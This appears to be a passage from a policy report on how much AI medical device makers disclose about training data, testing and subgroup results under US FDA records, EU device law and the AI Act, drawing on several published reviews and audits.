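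Devices already on the market by August 2028 will be exempt unless the maker significantly changes their design. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a model went on sale, so SenseTime could keep selling new copies of an unchanged SenseCare Chest DR Pro for years without following Article 13. Even without design changes, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation does not specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority, which matters a lot in countries where the state runs most hospitals.

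The European Commission could also narrow these duties before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements, including Article 13, because a product law already gives equal or better protection. Medical devices are an obvious candidate, since device law has its own rules on instructions for use. Those rules don't cover training data or subgroup results, so the case for limiting the Act's requirements on them is weaker.

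Makers also lack detailed guidance on what Article 13 requires. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the Act, and a maker that follows an officially listed standard can presume compliance with the matching requirement. According to the Johner Institute, the EU had listed only one standard, on quality management, by mid-October 2026, and the standards on transparency and data quality were still working drafts. Until the transparency standard is ready, each maker has to decide for itself when information about its data is "appropriate".

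The Act also creates a public database of high-risk AI systems, but most AI medical devices will not have to appear in it. Under *Article 49*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, the duty to register covers the systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as deciding who may receive public benefits. Medical devices generally count as high-risk because of Annex I instead, which lists product laws. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an organisation must register its use of a system only if the system is in Annex III and the organisation is a public body or acts for one.

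Software for emergency patient triage may be an exception, because it appears in Annex III and can also be a medical device. The Commission's draft guidelines, as quoted by RAPS, place such devices under Annex I. The amended Act requires makers of products covered by both annexes to follow the device assessment procedure, but that provision does not cover registration, so a cautious maker would register.

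The "high-risk" label doesn't require any other public record either. It doesn't change a product's device class, as OpenRegulatory points out, so a class IIb device that is high-risk under the AI Act still doesn't need a summary of safety and clinical performance.

### Information with no field

The table compares the main documents with some of the information that the recommendations call for.

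| Information | US 510(k) summary | EU summary of safety and clinical performance | AI Act instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No field | No field | When appropriate |
| Patients in the tests | For clinical tests, where applicable | As part of the clinical evaluation | When appropriate |
| Results for subgroups | No field | No separate field | When appropriate |
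| Known limits and risks | Adverse effects seen in clinical tests | Yes | Yes |
| Findings after sale | No field | Yes | No field |
| Products covered | Devices with 510(k) clearance, unless the maker filed a statement | Class III and implantable devices | High-risk systems, from August 2028, with exemptions |
| Readers | Public | Public | Deployers |

Intended use is the only subject that all three documents must cover in every case. No public document in the table has a field for training data, although WHO, the EU expert group and the three regulators all want makers to describe it. The AI Act will require the most detail about the AI itself, but that detail will go in a document for customers.

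Even a complete set of records would not reveal some risks. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (van Kolfschooten, 2023) distinguishes technical bias, such as too few older people in the training data, from contextual bias, which comes from how and where people use a tool. It argues that EU device law and the AI Act, then still a proposal, address technical bias but not contextual bias. Its examples of contextual bias include systems that require patients to enter their health data online. In 2022, about 36% of EU respondents aged 65 to 74 said they had never used the internet, compared with about 10% of all respondents. A maker could therefore publish excellent results for older patients without revealing that many of them could not use its product.

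When the required public records have no field for a piece of information, an auditor depends on what makers volunteer in scientific papers, on their websites or in independent product registers. One such register, the Health AI Register, was started by researchers at Radboud university medical center in the Netherlands under the name AI for Radiology. It lists radiology software with a CE mark and collects details that would otherwise take hours to find. But much of its content comes from the vendors, and no law obliges them to supply it.

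## What the public records of US medical devices show

The public records of most AI devices in the US contain little about the AI. For a review published in November 2025, researchers read the public summaries of 1,012 devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2024. They scored each summary in 17 categories covering how the maker developed the model and how well the model performs. The average AI Characteristics Transparency Reporting (ACTR) score was 3.3 out of 17, or 19%. Nearly half of the summaries included no clinical study, and more than half included no performance figure.

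The ACTR score largely measures what makers publish beyond the legal minimum, since the rule on 510(k) summaries doesn't mention training data or results for subgroups. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the maker broke the law.

### The effect of the 2021 principles

The same researchers compared summaries for devices from before and after the FDA, Health Canada and MHRA issued their ten principles in 2021. They estimated an improvement of 0.88 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.23. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it amounts to less than one extra category per device, or about five percentage points.

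The comparison cannot show that the principles caused the increase, because other things changed around the same time. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* that the FDA had already published an action plan for AI software in January 2021. The mix of devices also changed, with radiology accounting for 62% of the AI devices the FDA authorised from 2016 to 2019 and 86% of those from 2020 to 2022, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. If radiology companies tend to disclose more than others, the average score would rise even if no company changed how much it disclosed.

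The estimate could also miss part of the principles' effect, because a maker can follow them by improving its manual without adding anything to its 510(k) summary. To isolate the effect, researchers would need a comparison group, such as similar devices without AI from the same years.

### What nearly every summary contains

Muralidharan and colleagues used items based on CONSORT-AI to review the summaries of 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found the intended use in 98.0% of the summaries. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined 168 devices from 2024, of which 159 had 510(k) clearance. For 155 of those 159 (97.5%), they could identify the older device that the maker used for comparison. The 510(k) rule explicitly requires both items in every summary,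 and makers evidently comply when an item is mandatory.

Each summary names the older device, so anyone can trace a product's ancestry from one summary to the next. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, did this for 98 radiology tools that detect, diagnose or prioritise suspected disease. They found that Transpara, a breast cancer detection tool, had gained clearance by comparison with OsteoDetect, which detects broken bones. Makers of later breast cancer tools compared their products with Transpara. The FDA's definition of substantial equivalence allows this, but a hospital could easily assume that "equivalent" devices are for the same disease.

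Summaries are less consistent about the kind of AI in the device. In *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues found a specific term for the AI in 55.8% of 1,016 devices' records, only basic AI terms in 28.6%, and no detail about the AI in 15.6%. This standard was lenient, since they counted "machine learning" as specific. Muralidharan and colleagues found information on the machine learning technique in only 31.6% of the summaries they reviewed. The name of a technique doesn't help a hospital much, because two tools that both use deep learning can differ greatly in quality.

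### Tests and results

Most summaries mention a test of the device's performance, but many leave out basic facts about the test. Of the 692 summaries in the sample, 70.4% contained a performance study from before authorisation, but only 46.1% gave detailed results and only 37.1% gave the number of people in the study.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, asked a narrower question about 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. They looked for a clinical performance study and separated makers that said they had none from makers that didn't mention the subject:

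- 505 devices (55.9%) had a clinical performance study in the record.
- 218 (24.1%) had an explicit statement that there was no such study.
- 180 (19.9%) had neither.

The 218 devices lack evidence from clinical studies, but their makers disclosed this. For the 180, an outsider can't tell whether the maker did a study and left it out or never did one. Some devices, such as software that creates work lists for radiologists, arguably don't need a clinical study, so the 24.1% is not the share of makers that neglected their duty.

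Windecker and colleagues could not determine the study design from the public record for 259 of the 505 devices with a study. Of the remaining studies, 193 were retrospective, meaning the maker tested the device on existing data. Another 41 were prospective, with data collected for the purpose, but not randomised, and 12 were randomised trials. A retrospective study can be a good test of whether software recognises a disease on a scan, but it cannot show what happens when a busy radiologist has to decide whether to believe the software's output.

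Tests with a human user are rare in the public records. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, found them for 56 of 717 radiology devices (8%), although people use most such tools alongside their own judgement. They found prospective testing for 33 devices (5%) and clinical testing for 208 (29%). Only six devices had all three kinds of testing.

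A buyer would probably look first for sensitivity, the share of patients with a disease whom the device correctly flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly does not flag. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covered 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Sensitivity appeared in 24.0% of the summaries and specificity in 22.0%. The area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a device separates patients with a disease from those without it, appeared in 6.2%.

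The published figures also tend to be good. Windecker and colleagues report that a large proportion of the devices with figures scored above 0.80 (80% for sensitivity and specificity). Makers have more reason to publish good results than poor ones, so a hospital should not assume that devices without figures perform as well.

### Patients and training data

For most US devices, the public summary would not tell a hospital whether the maker tested the product on patients like its own. In the sample of 692, only 22.1% of summaries had any demographic information about the test data. Muralidharan and colleagues found the following:

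- age in 134 summaries (19.4%)
- race or ethnicity in 25 (3.6%)
- socioeconomic information in 6 (0.9%).

These figures come from the paper's results section, and other parts of the paper contradict some of them. The abstract gives the share without age as 81.6%, but the count of 134 implies 80.6%. The discussion gives the share for race or ethnicity as 14.5%, far above what the count of 25 devices implies.

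Age matters because an algorithm that works on adults may fail on children. The same review found 69 devices authorised for children, most of them also for adults. A paediatric hospital would need to know how many children the maker included in its tests, but for about four-fifths of all devices the summary gives no ages.

Public records contain more information about newer devices. Of the 168 devices from 2024, 73 (43.5%) had information on patients' sex and 26 (15.5%) on race or ethnicity. Two of them, Radify Triage and SmartChest, check chest X-rays, as SenseTime's SenseCare Chest DR Pro does. Almarie and colleagues list Radify Triage with a sensitivity of 94.4% to 94.8%, a specificity of 96.4% to 97.9%, and test data in which 45.4% of patients were women. They list SmartChest with a sensitivity of 92.7% to 93.3%, a specificity of 90% to 97.3%, and a similar share of women. They did not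 find the patients' race or ethnicity for either tool. A hospital could still learn much more from the public record about these two tools than about SenseCare Chest DR Pro.

Where makers do publish a breakdown of their test patients, clinics can use it to spot gaps in the evidence. The Notal Vision system scans patients' eyes at home to monitor retinal disease, and its entry shows that about 96% of the test patients were White. A clinic with mostly Black patients would know to ask for more evidence.

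The route to market seems to affect whether a device's public record includes figures for race or ethnicity. In the table of devices that Almarie and colleagues published, six of the nine De Novo devices have these figures, compared with 20 of the 159 devices with 510(k) clearance (12.6%). Nine devices are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference makes sense because the FDA's own reviewers write the De Novo summaries and have no older device to cite for comparison.

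Fewer makers describe the data used to train their models. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed up on Windecker's 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and found a study of the model's development for 91 (10.1%). Youssef and colleagues searched 510(k) summaries, product web pages and scientific papers for information about their 98 radiology tools. They found that only one maker gave access to its training data and that none had published its instructions to the people who labelled its images.

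Youssef and colleagues also looked for how each maker had established the "ground truth", the reference answer used to judge whether the software is right. They found no explanation for 56 of the 98 tools. For another 27, they found that experts had decided the reference answer, but they did not find the experts' qualifications. Only seven makers had used biopsies. These details affect what every published result means. If the reference answer is a single radiologist's opinion, a sensitivity of 95% shows only that the software usually agrees with that radiologist.

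### Registered trials and patient outcomes

An accurate tool can find more disease without helping anyone live longer, for example if doctors would have found the same cases a day later. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of benefit to patients for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

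| Evidence in public sources | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed paper on the trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial that mainly measured outcomes for patients | 3 | 0.2% |

Three of the 34 trials mainly measured outcomes for patients, which included death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities. Another 28 mainly measured accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit, and the remaining three measured processes such as the efficiency of the work. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. Only nine trials reported results for subgroups, and three of those covered race or ethnicity.

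The census's title claims more than its evidence supports. The team found registered trials by following links from the FDA's summary pages, so it would have missed any trial that those pages don't mention. It also ran an automated search of a database of medical papers for device names together with words such as "mortality". Other reviews found more prospective testing in smaller samples. Windecker and colleagues counted 53 devices with prospective studies, including randomised ones, and Sivakumar and colleagues counted 33 in radiology alone, where the census found only three registered trials. Presumably many makers ran prospective tests that they didn't register, or whose registration the FDA's page doesn't show. The census also describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table classes four as retrospective.

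The census found public records linking three devices to a trial of patient outcomes. Other devices may also have had such trials, but even if the team had missed nine out of every ten, the true number would be only about 30 devices, or 2% of the total. Lin and colleagues, who used a different method, also found patient outcomes for only three of their 691 devices.

Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare AI devices with other 510(k) devices, which generally don't need a clinical trial either and might do just as poorly.

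### The results by item

The table gives the percentage of all devices in each sample for which reviewers found the information. Some percentages differ from those in the papers because the papers sometimes count only the devices with a clinical study.

| Information in the public record | Muralidharan and colleagues: 692 devices, to 2023 | Lin and colleagues: 691 devices, to July 2023 | Windecker and colleagues: 903 devices, to August 2024 | Almarie and colleagues: 168 devices, 2024 |
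|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | 98.0% | | | |
| Machine learning technique | 31.6% | | | |
| Performance study or its design | 70.4% | 53.3% | 55.9% | |
| Number of people in the study | 37.1% | 46.7% | | |
| Number of study sites | | 18.4% | | |
| Prospective study | | 7.7% | 5.9% | |
| Sensitivity | | 24.0% | 20.3% | 32.1% |
| Specificity | | 22.0% | 19.5% | 29.2% |
| Patients' age | 19.4% | | | |
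| Patients' sex | | | | 43.5% |
| Patients' race or ethnicity | 3.6% | 4.5% | | 15.5% |
| Sex subgroups | | 7.1% | 16.1% | |
| Age subgroups | | 5.4% | 13.0% | |
| Results by race or ethnicity | | 2.5% | | |
| Socioeconomic information | 0.9% | | | |
| Possible harm to health | 2.0% | 6.1% | | |
| Scientific paper | 1.9% | 39.4% | | |

Intended use is the only item in the table that nearly every maker reports. Most also report some kind of performance study. Between a fifth and a third of summaries include sensitivity and specificity. Makers almost never report socioeconomic information, possible harm, results by race, or the labelling instructions that Youssef and colleagues looked for.

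The public record for Brainomix 360 e-ASPECTS, software that helps doctors assess brain scans, does describe possible harm. According to Muralidharan and colleagues, it includes warnings that the software could score a scan incorrectly, be used on the wrong kind of patient, or fail altogether. None of these warnings reveals a trade secret, and most makers of diagnostic software could write something similar.

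### Why the percentages differ

The samples of 692 and 691 devices are almost identical because both teams included every device on the FDA's list up to 2023. Differences in their results must come mainly from how the teams searched and what they counted.

The largest difference is in the number of devices with scientific papers. Muralidharan and colleagues counted a device only if its summary linked to a paper, and found 13 (1.9%). Lin and colleagues searched two databases of medical literature for each device by name, maker and institution, and found papers for 272 (39.4%). A hospital that reads only the FDA's record will miss most of the published research, but it has a reasonable chance of finding some if it searches the literature.

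The two teams also counted demographics differently. Muralidharan and colleagues found demographic information in 22.1% of summaries, and Lin and colleagues found it in 4.5%. Lin's team sorted all 31 devices it counted by the share of patients from racial or ethnic minorities, so it apparently counted only summaries that gave that share. Its figure is therefore more comparable to the 3.6% of summaries in which Muralidharan's team found race or ethnicity, and those two results are close.

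The choice of denominator causes other differences. Windecker's team found that sensitivity was reported for 36.2% of the 505 devices with a clinical study. Those devices make up 20.3% of all 903, slightly less than the share in Lin's review. The two teams also used different criteria for sex and age subgroups. Lin's team counted a device only if the summary reported performance separately for each group. Windecker's team recorded whether "information" on the groups was available, which may sometimes have been only the number of men and women.

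Reviewers also make mistakes. In Muralidharan's review, a single expert read each summary, and the team discussed only the unclear cases. The device table by Almarie and colleagues lists the same sensitivity and specificity ranges for a sepsis prediction tool and a radiology product, which looks like a copying error. So a difference of two or three percentage points between reviews probably isn't meaningful.

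The six reviews cover many of the same devices, so their sample sizes can't be meaningfully added together. The samples of 1,012, 692, 691, 903, 168 and 1,357 devices total 4,823, but *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* counted only 1,430 authorisations by the end of 2025. A device from 2018 probably appears in five of the six reviews. The reviews' poor results are therefore closer to several readings of the same documents than to six independent pieces of evidence, and their agreement mainly shows that the readings are reliable.

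The number of products is smaller still, because the FDA's list counts authorisations, and a product is listed again when its maker obtains a new clearance for an updated version. The SKOUT system, which looks for growths in the bowel, received two clearances in 2024, for example. Frequently updated products therefore affect the percentages more than others.

### Recalls and reports of harm

The FDA's databases of incidents and recalls add some information about what happened after sale. In November 2024, Lin and colleagues searched both databases for the 691 devices in their study. They found 489 reports of adverse events involving 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Makers had recalled 40 devices a total of 113 times, and 85 of those recalls were for software problems. In some cases the software lost scans or sent them to the wrong patient's file, and in others it miscalculated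 a dose.

These low numbers do not show that the other devices are safe, because the databases miss any harm that nobody traces to the software. The US records are also incomplete. Ren and colleagues searched for the 903 devices in the FDA's incident database and in safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries, and found 25 devices that appeared only in the European notices.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether makers recall devices more often when the record contains no clinical study. The raw figures suggest that they do:

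| Clinical study in the record | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Stated that there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not mentioned | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Much of this difference may come from the type of device. Makers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that are purely software. After adjusting for such factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that the risk of recall was 39% higher for devices whose record doesn't mention a clinical study than for those whose record does, with a plausible range from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. They present this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the effect was real, which is a weak standard. There were only 43 recalls in total, too few to show whether the risk differs, so a hospital should not treat a missing study as a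 predictor of recall.

### Whether disclosure is improving

Disclosure has improved on several items, mostly from a very low level. Besides the rise in the ACTR score, the best evidence is Lin and colleagues' comparison of 437 earlier devices with 254 later ones.

| Information | Earlier devices | Later devices |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in subgroups | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Test or validation data online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
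| Whether the data were retrospective or prospective | 39.4% | 52.4% |
| Results on efficacy | 23.8% | 35.8% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| Scientific paper | 43.7% | 31.9% |

Lin and colleagues describe the later group as devices cleared in or after 2021. The numbers don't fit that description, because Muralidharan and colleagues count 370 authorisations from 2021 to 2023. The dividing line was probably near the end of 2021, soon after the three regulators issued their principles. That timing makes the comparison more relevant to the principles, but not conclusive. In 2024, the median time between submission and authorisation was 162 days, according to Almarie and colleagues. If reviews took about as long in 2021, makers had submitted many of the first "later" devices before the principles existed. Lin and colleagues also did not adjust for the changing mix of products.

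The two declines in the table may have innocent explanations. Newer devices will have fewer papers because researchers need time to study a product and publish their work. The fall in safety assessments is harder to explain. Some of the assessments that Lin and colleagues quote are tests of electrical safety or of materials that touch the patient, which a software-only product doesn't need. A shift towards software could explain part of the fall, but the study did not test this.

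The share of devices reporting race or ethnicity more than quadrupled, from 3.6% for devices up to 2023 to 15.5% for those in 2024. Almarie and colleagues found 26 such devices in a single year, while Muralidharan and colleagues had found 25 in the previous 28 years. The two teams worked separately and may have applied different standards, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. In 2024, 84.5% of devices still did not report this information.

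The 2024 sample is also probably incomplete. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* counts 792 authorisations from 2023 to 2025, including 331 in 2025. Sivakumar and colleagues count 221 in 2023, which leaves about 240 for 2024, well above the 168 that Almarie and colleagues examined. The public records of the missing devices might contain more or less information than those in the sample.

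Reviews that cover every device since 1995 make recent progress hard to see. Of the 860 devices in the combined total (692 up to 2023 and 168 from 2024), 51, or 5.9%, have information on race or ethnicity. For a hospital choosing between current products, the latest year's results are more useful than the long-run average.

The detailed reviews cover few if any devices authorised after 2024, although the FDA's list grew by about 500 devices between then and June 2026. The reviews therefore cannot show whether device makers have started to follow the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025.

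## What European medical device makers disclose

For most AI devices in Europe, the law requires no public summary like the FDA's, so outsiders depend on what makers choose to publish. Fehr and colleagues assessed the public information about 14 radiology products on the European market in January 2023. The median transparency score was 29.1%, and scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. The team found no public information about the training data for half of the products.

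### How the audit worked

The team selected every available product that the Health AI Register listed in class IIb on 4 January 2023. The 14 products came from 13 vendors, with two from SenseTime. Four analyse chest X-rays, three analyse CT scans of the lungs, three analyse MRI scans of the prostate, and the other four analyse mammograms or ultrasound images.

For each product, the team gathered information from the register, EUDAMED, the vendor's website, and any open-access scientific papers with an author from the vendor. Jana Fehr, the lead author, then scored each answer to 55 questions as 0, 0.5 or 1, as in the 2022 pilot. Judging by the percentages published for individual products, 20 of the questions concerned ethics, 16 development, 12 validation, and the remaining seven intended use and caveats.

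### Results by subject

The table shows how many of the 14 products had at least some public information on each subject, except in the row on intended use, which counts only complete answers.

| Information | Products (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | 13 |
| Intended use, in full | 11 |
| Clinicians' part in development | 10 |
| Performance results | 10 |
| Comparison with human experts | 8 |
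| Summary of the machine learning method | 7 |
| Anything about the training data | 7 |
| Any caveat | 7 |
| Performance across demographic groups | 5 |
| Consent and removal of patients' identities | 4 |
| Characteristics of the patients in the training data | 3 |
| How experts labelled the training data | 3 |
| Possible harm from wrong results | 1 |
| Uncertainty of the predictions | 0 |
| Monitoring for bias | 0 |
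| How outsiders could audit the software | 0 |

The details missing about intended use were small but practical. For example, SenseTime did not state whether SenseCare Chest DR Pro needs X-rays taken from the front, from the side or both. Siemens Healthineers did not specify the scanner settings its prostate software requires.

The good result for intended use applies to vendors' own descriptions of their products. Official statements of intended use are harder to get. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) identified 15 AI devices for intensive care on the EU market. For those sold only in the EU, it relied on manufacturers' websites because the official statements are not public. The official statements may also be incomplete, since the definition in EU device law does not specify what they must contain, as *How AI should be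 used in radiology* (2024) points out.

Vendors disclosed much less about development. For five products, they disclosed how they selected the training data and how many samples they used. For two products, the team could identify the manufacturers of the scanners used for the training images, but not the scanner models. These details matter to hospitals with different scanners because software can perform worse on images from unfamiliar equipment.

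Ethics was the weakest large group of questions, with an average score of 16.6% and a top score of 32.5%. The team found cybersecurity certificates on two vendors' websites and data protection certificates on three. Only Oxipit discussed the harm a wrong result could do, which it considered negligible. More than a third of the questions concerned ethics, so these low marks pull down every total. Without the ethics questions, the top total would be 27 out of 35, or 77%, instead of 61%. A hospital that mainly wants to know about patients and test results should therefore look at those items separately.

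The caveats that vendors did publish were useful. ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of the breast cancer tool Transpara, reported that Western populations were overrepresented in its training data and that this might explain weaker results in an Asian setting. Aidence reported that it had evaluated its lung nodule tool at only one site, with one scanner. But no vendor covered all three limits the team looked for: patient groups, clinical settings and scanner models.

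EUDAMED added little information, partly because registration was still voluntary and only four of the audited products were in the database. None of their entries described how the vendor had designed, developed or tested the product. Only the entry for SenseCare Chest DR Pro, which had the second-lowest score in the audit, included a warning or any information about a clinical investigation. EUDAMED and the radiology register also disagreed on Transpara's risk class, with EUDAMED listing it as class IIa and the register as class IIb.

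### The highest and lowest scores

Vara, made by a German company of the same name, was the most transparent product, with 33.5 points. It identifies normal mammograms in breast cancer screening. SenseTime's SenseCare Lung Pro, which looks for nodules and pneumonia on CT scans, scored lowest, with 3.5 points.

| Information | Vara | SenseCare Lung Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Clear | Format of the results unclear |
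| Characteristics of the training patients | Yes | No |
| How experts labelled the training data | Yes | No |
| Validation results | In scientific papers | None found |
| Results by make of scanner | Yes | No |
| Results by ethnicity | No | No |
| Patient groups with too little data | Elderly women | None named |
| Possible harm from wrong results | No | No |
| Monitoring for bias | No | No |

Vara also published results by screening site and breast density, from which a hospital in another country could learn a lot. But Vara did not warn that nobody had yet tested the software outside Germany, so a buyer would have to work that out from the papers.

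The biggest difference between the two products is that Vara's maker had published scientific papers. The ten products with papers scored between 22.7% and 60.9%, while the four without scored between 6.4% and 11.8%. One reason is that many of the audit's questions come from guidelines for writing such papers, so a single paper can provide answers to a dozen of them. Another is that vendors without papers did not publish their validation results anywhere else the team looked. Publishing more papers does not guarantee a higher score, though, as Transpara had nine and Vara only two.

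### How reliable the scores are

Only one person scored the products, so nobody knows how closely a second scorer would have agreed. Vara leads the runner-up, Annalise Enterprise CXR, by 2.5 points, or five half marks, which a slightly stricter scorer could erase. The gap between the best product without a paper and the worst product with one is twelve half marks, which is much harder to attribute to one person's judgement.

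Fehr's team spent no more than ten minutes on each vendor's website, so they may have missed something. They argue that this limit is realistic because few people would spend hours searching for such information. That is fair for patients, but a hospital about to buy the software would presumably search for longer.

The team also ignored papers behind a paywall and papers without an author from the vendor. The second rule makes sense in a study of what vendors disclose, but it excludes many papers a hospital could read. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* that 45% of the 421 papers they added to an earlier collection on European radiology AI were independent of the vendor.

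The scores measure whether information was available, not whether it was correct or up to date. The team could not tell whether the information described the version of the software then on sale. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in studies of software that analyses images of the eye. Only 27% of the 131 studies reported the version clearly.

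### Newer evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the audit, so whether the median has risen since January 2023 is unknown. The closest newer study is about US devices. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI, such as fairness and robustness. They report that 24.7% of 519 summaries had no evidence on any of the six, but this figure omits 586 summaries they had already excluded for lacking such evidence. Including those raises the share to about 65%.

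Newer European studies mostly count scientific papers instead of scoring disclosure. This measure is cruder but still informative, because papers made such a difference in the audit. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) found peer-reviewed papers for only 36 of 100 CE-marked radiology products in 2020. An update by Antonissen and colleagues found papers for 66% of 173 products by March 2023.

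Part of the increase comes from products having had more time to accumulate papers. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with papers rose from 39% to 81%. The figures imply that about half of the 88 newly listed products also had papers, a higher share than in the whole market in 2020.

The papers did not become much more useful to hospitals. Most still tested accuracy or technical performance. Just under a quarter looked at effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs, about the same share as before. The share of prospective studies fell from 19% to 16%, although that could be chance. Prospective evidence is also scarce for software that speeds up MRI scans. *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI* (2025) found only four articles (19%) that prospectively tested such software's effect on diagnosis.

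A more recent review, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the gaps persist. It covered 16 lung nodule products on the European market in January 2025. Six had no peer-reviewed paper. The other ten had 60 studies between them, of which four were prospective and none measured patient outcomes. The reviewers also asked the vendors to confirm what their products could do, and ten of the 16 answered. Two of the four sets of screening recommendations in the review cover nodules inside the airways and cystic lesions, but none of the products supports detecting either.

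Outside radiology, Ong and colleagues found 36 eye-imaging products, 35 of them approved in the EU. Only seven (19%) had no published evidence, but the studies of the others often left out basic facts about the patients. The studies used 192 datasets and reported patients' age for 52% of them, sex for 51% and ethnicity for 21%. When the team wrote to the 28 manufacturers for more information, 18 did not reply.

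Pathology products had less evidence. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 26 products for the European and British markets that analyse images of stained tissue. Only 11 (42%) had a peer-reviewed study that tested the software on data from an institution that had not supplied the training data. Such tests matter because laboratories prepare and scan their slides differently. Of the 26 products, 24 had reached the market under older rules that let makers certify this type of software themselves, so no independent body had to review the evidence.

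British hospitals also have little evidence from British patients, since few makers publish such tests. Matthews and colleagues found only two pathology products with public evidence of a test on outside data from British patients. The MHRA's public register is of limited help because it does not name the devices, as Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) note in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. Of the 20 regulators whose databases they examined, very few publish the clinical studies that makers submit. The US and Japan were among the exceptions.

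### Voluntary guidelines and trade secrets

Fehr and colleagues think the scores were low mainly because the guidelines are voluntary, but they also mention developers' limited understanding of ethics and the vague definition of transparency. Their audit cannot test the main explanation because it included no vendors legally required to disclose. US evidence supports that explanation, since makers include the older comparison device in nearly every 510(k) summary, as the law requires. But Vara's maker and SenseTime sold their products under the same European law and disclosed very different amounts, so the law cannot be the only influence.

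Vague guidelines probably matter as well, because a vendor that wants to be open still has to guess what to publish. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 29 researchers in February 2025. In a survey beforehand, participants most often chose putting broad principles such as transparency into practice as the biggest challenge in trustworthy healthcare AI.

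To address both problems, Fehr and colleagues want the law to specify what vendors must disclose and to require them to disclose it to everyone, not only to regulators. Vendors would enter the information in EUDAMED to avoid maintaining it in several places, and regulators could make this entry a condition of approval. The EU's AI Act will not achieve public disclosure, because the information it requires goes to the organisations that use a system. *Guiding AI in radiology* (2025), by the European Society of Radiology, suggests that vendors could present that information in a model card that includes the age, gender and ethnicity of the patients in the training data.

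The main objection is that such details are trade secrets. A vendor may have spent years collecting and labelling its images, and a competitor could save time by learning where they came from and how experts labelled them. Matthews and colleagues find it understandable that vendors hesitate to share information at an early stage, when doing so could weaken their market position. Manufacturers can also claim that the evidence they give regulators is commercially sensitive, according to Ong and colleagues (2026).

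Fehr and colleagues reply that openness will probably speed up the adoption of medical AI by making it safer and more reliable. This may be true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the whole industry would share the benefit while the vendor that discloses would bear the cost. A legal duty to disclose would reduce this problem, since competitors would have to disclose the same things. Ong and colleagues argue instead that the health systems that pay for a device, the clinicians who use it and the patients who depend on it can reasonably expect to see all the evidence on its performance and safety. For test results, at least, this expectation seems more important than a vendor's commercial interests.

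Protecting trade secrets also cannot explain many of the disclosure gaps the audit found. A competitor could not copy a product by learning the ages of the patients in its tests or how the vendor monitors it for bias. Even the labelling process is not always secret, since the makers of Vara, Annalise Enterprise CXR and the heart ultrasound tool Us2.v1 had described theirs.

The objection is much stronger when it concerns the training data itself. Fehr and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about access to this data. They removed a question about whether researchers or regulators could access it because they did not consider access necessary for trustworthy AI, but they also write that researchers and auditors need the data to measure bias. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) supports the second view, arguing that checking whether training data is representative requires access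 to at least some of it, and that current disclosure rules often do not provide this access.

A public summary of the training data would protect most of what vendors want to keep secret, but readers would have to trust that it was accurate. To address this, a notified body could check the summary against the data in confidence. Hospitals would then know whose scans the software was trained on without the vendor having to publish any images.

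## Prediction tools in hospital record systems: the US disclosure rule and its repeal

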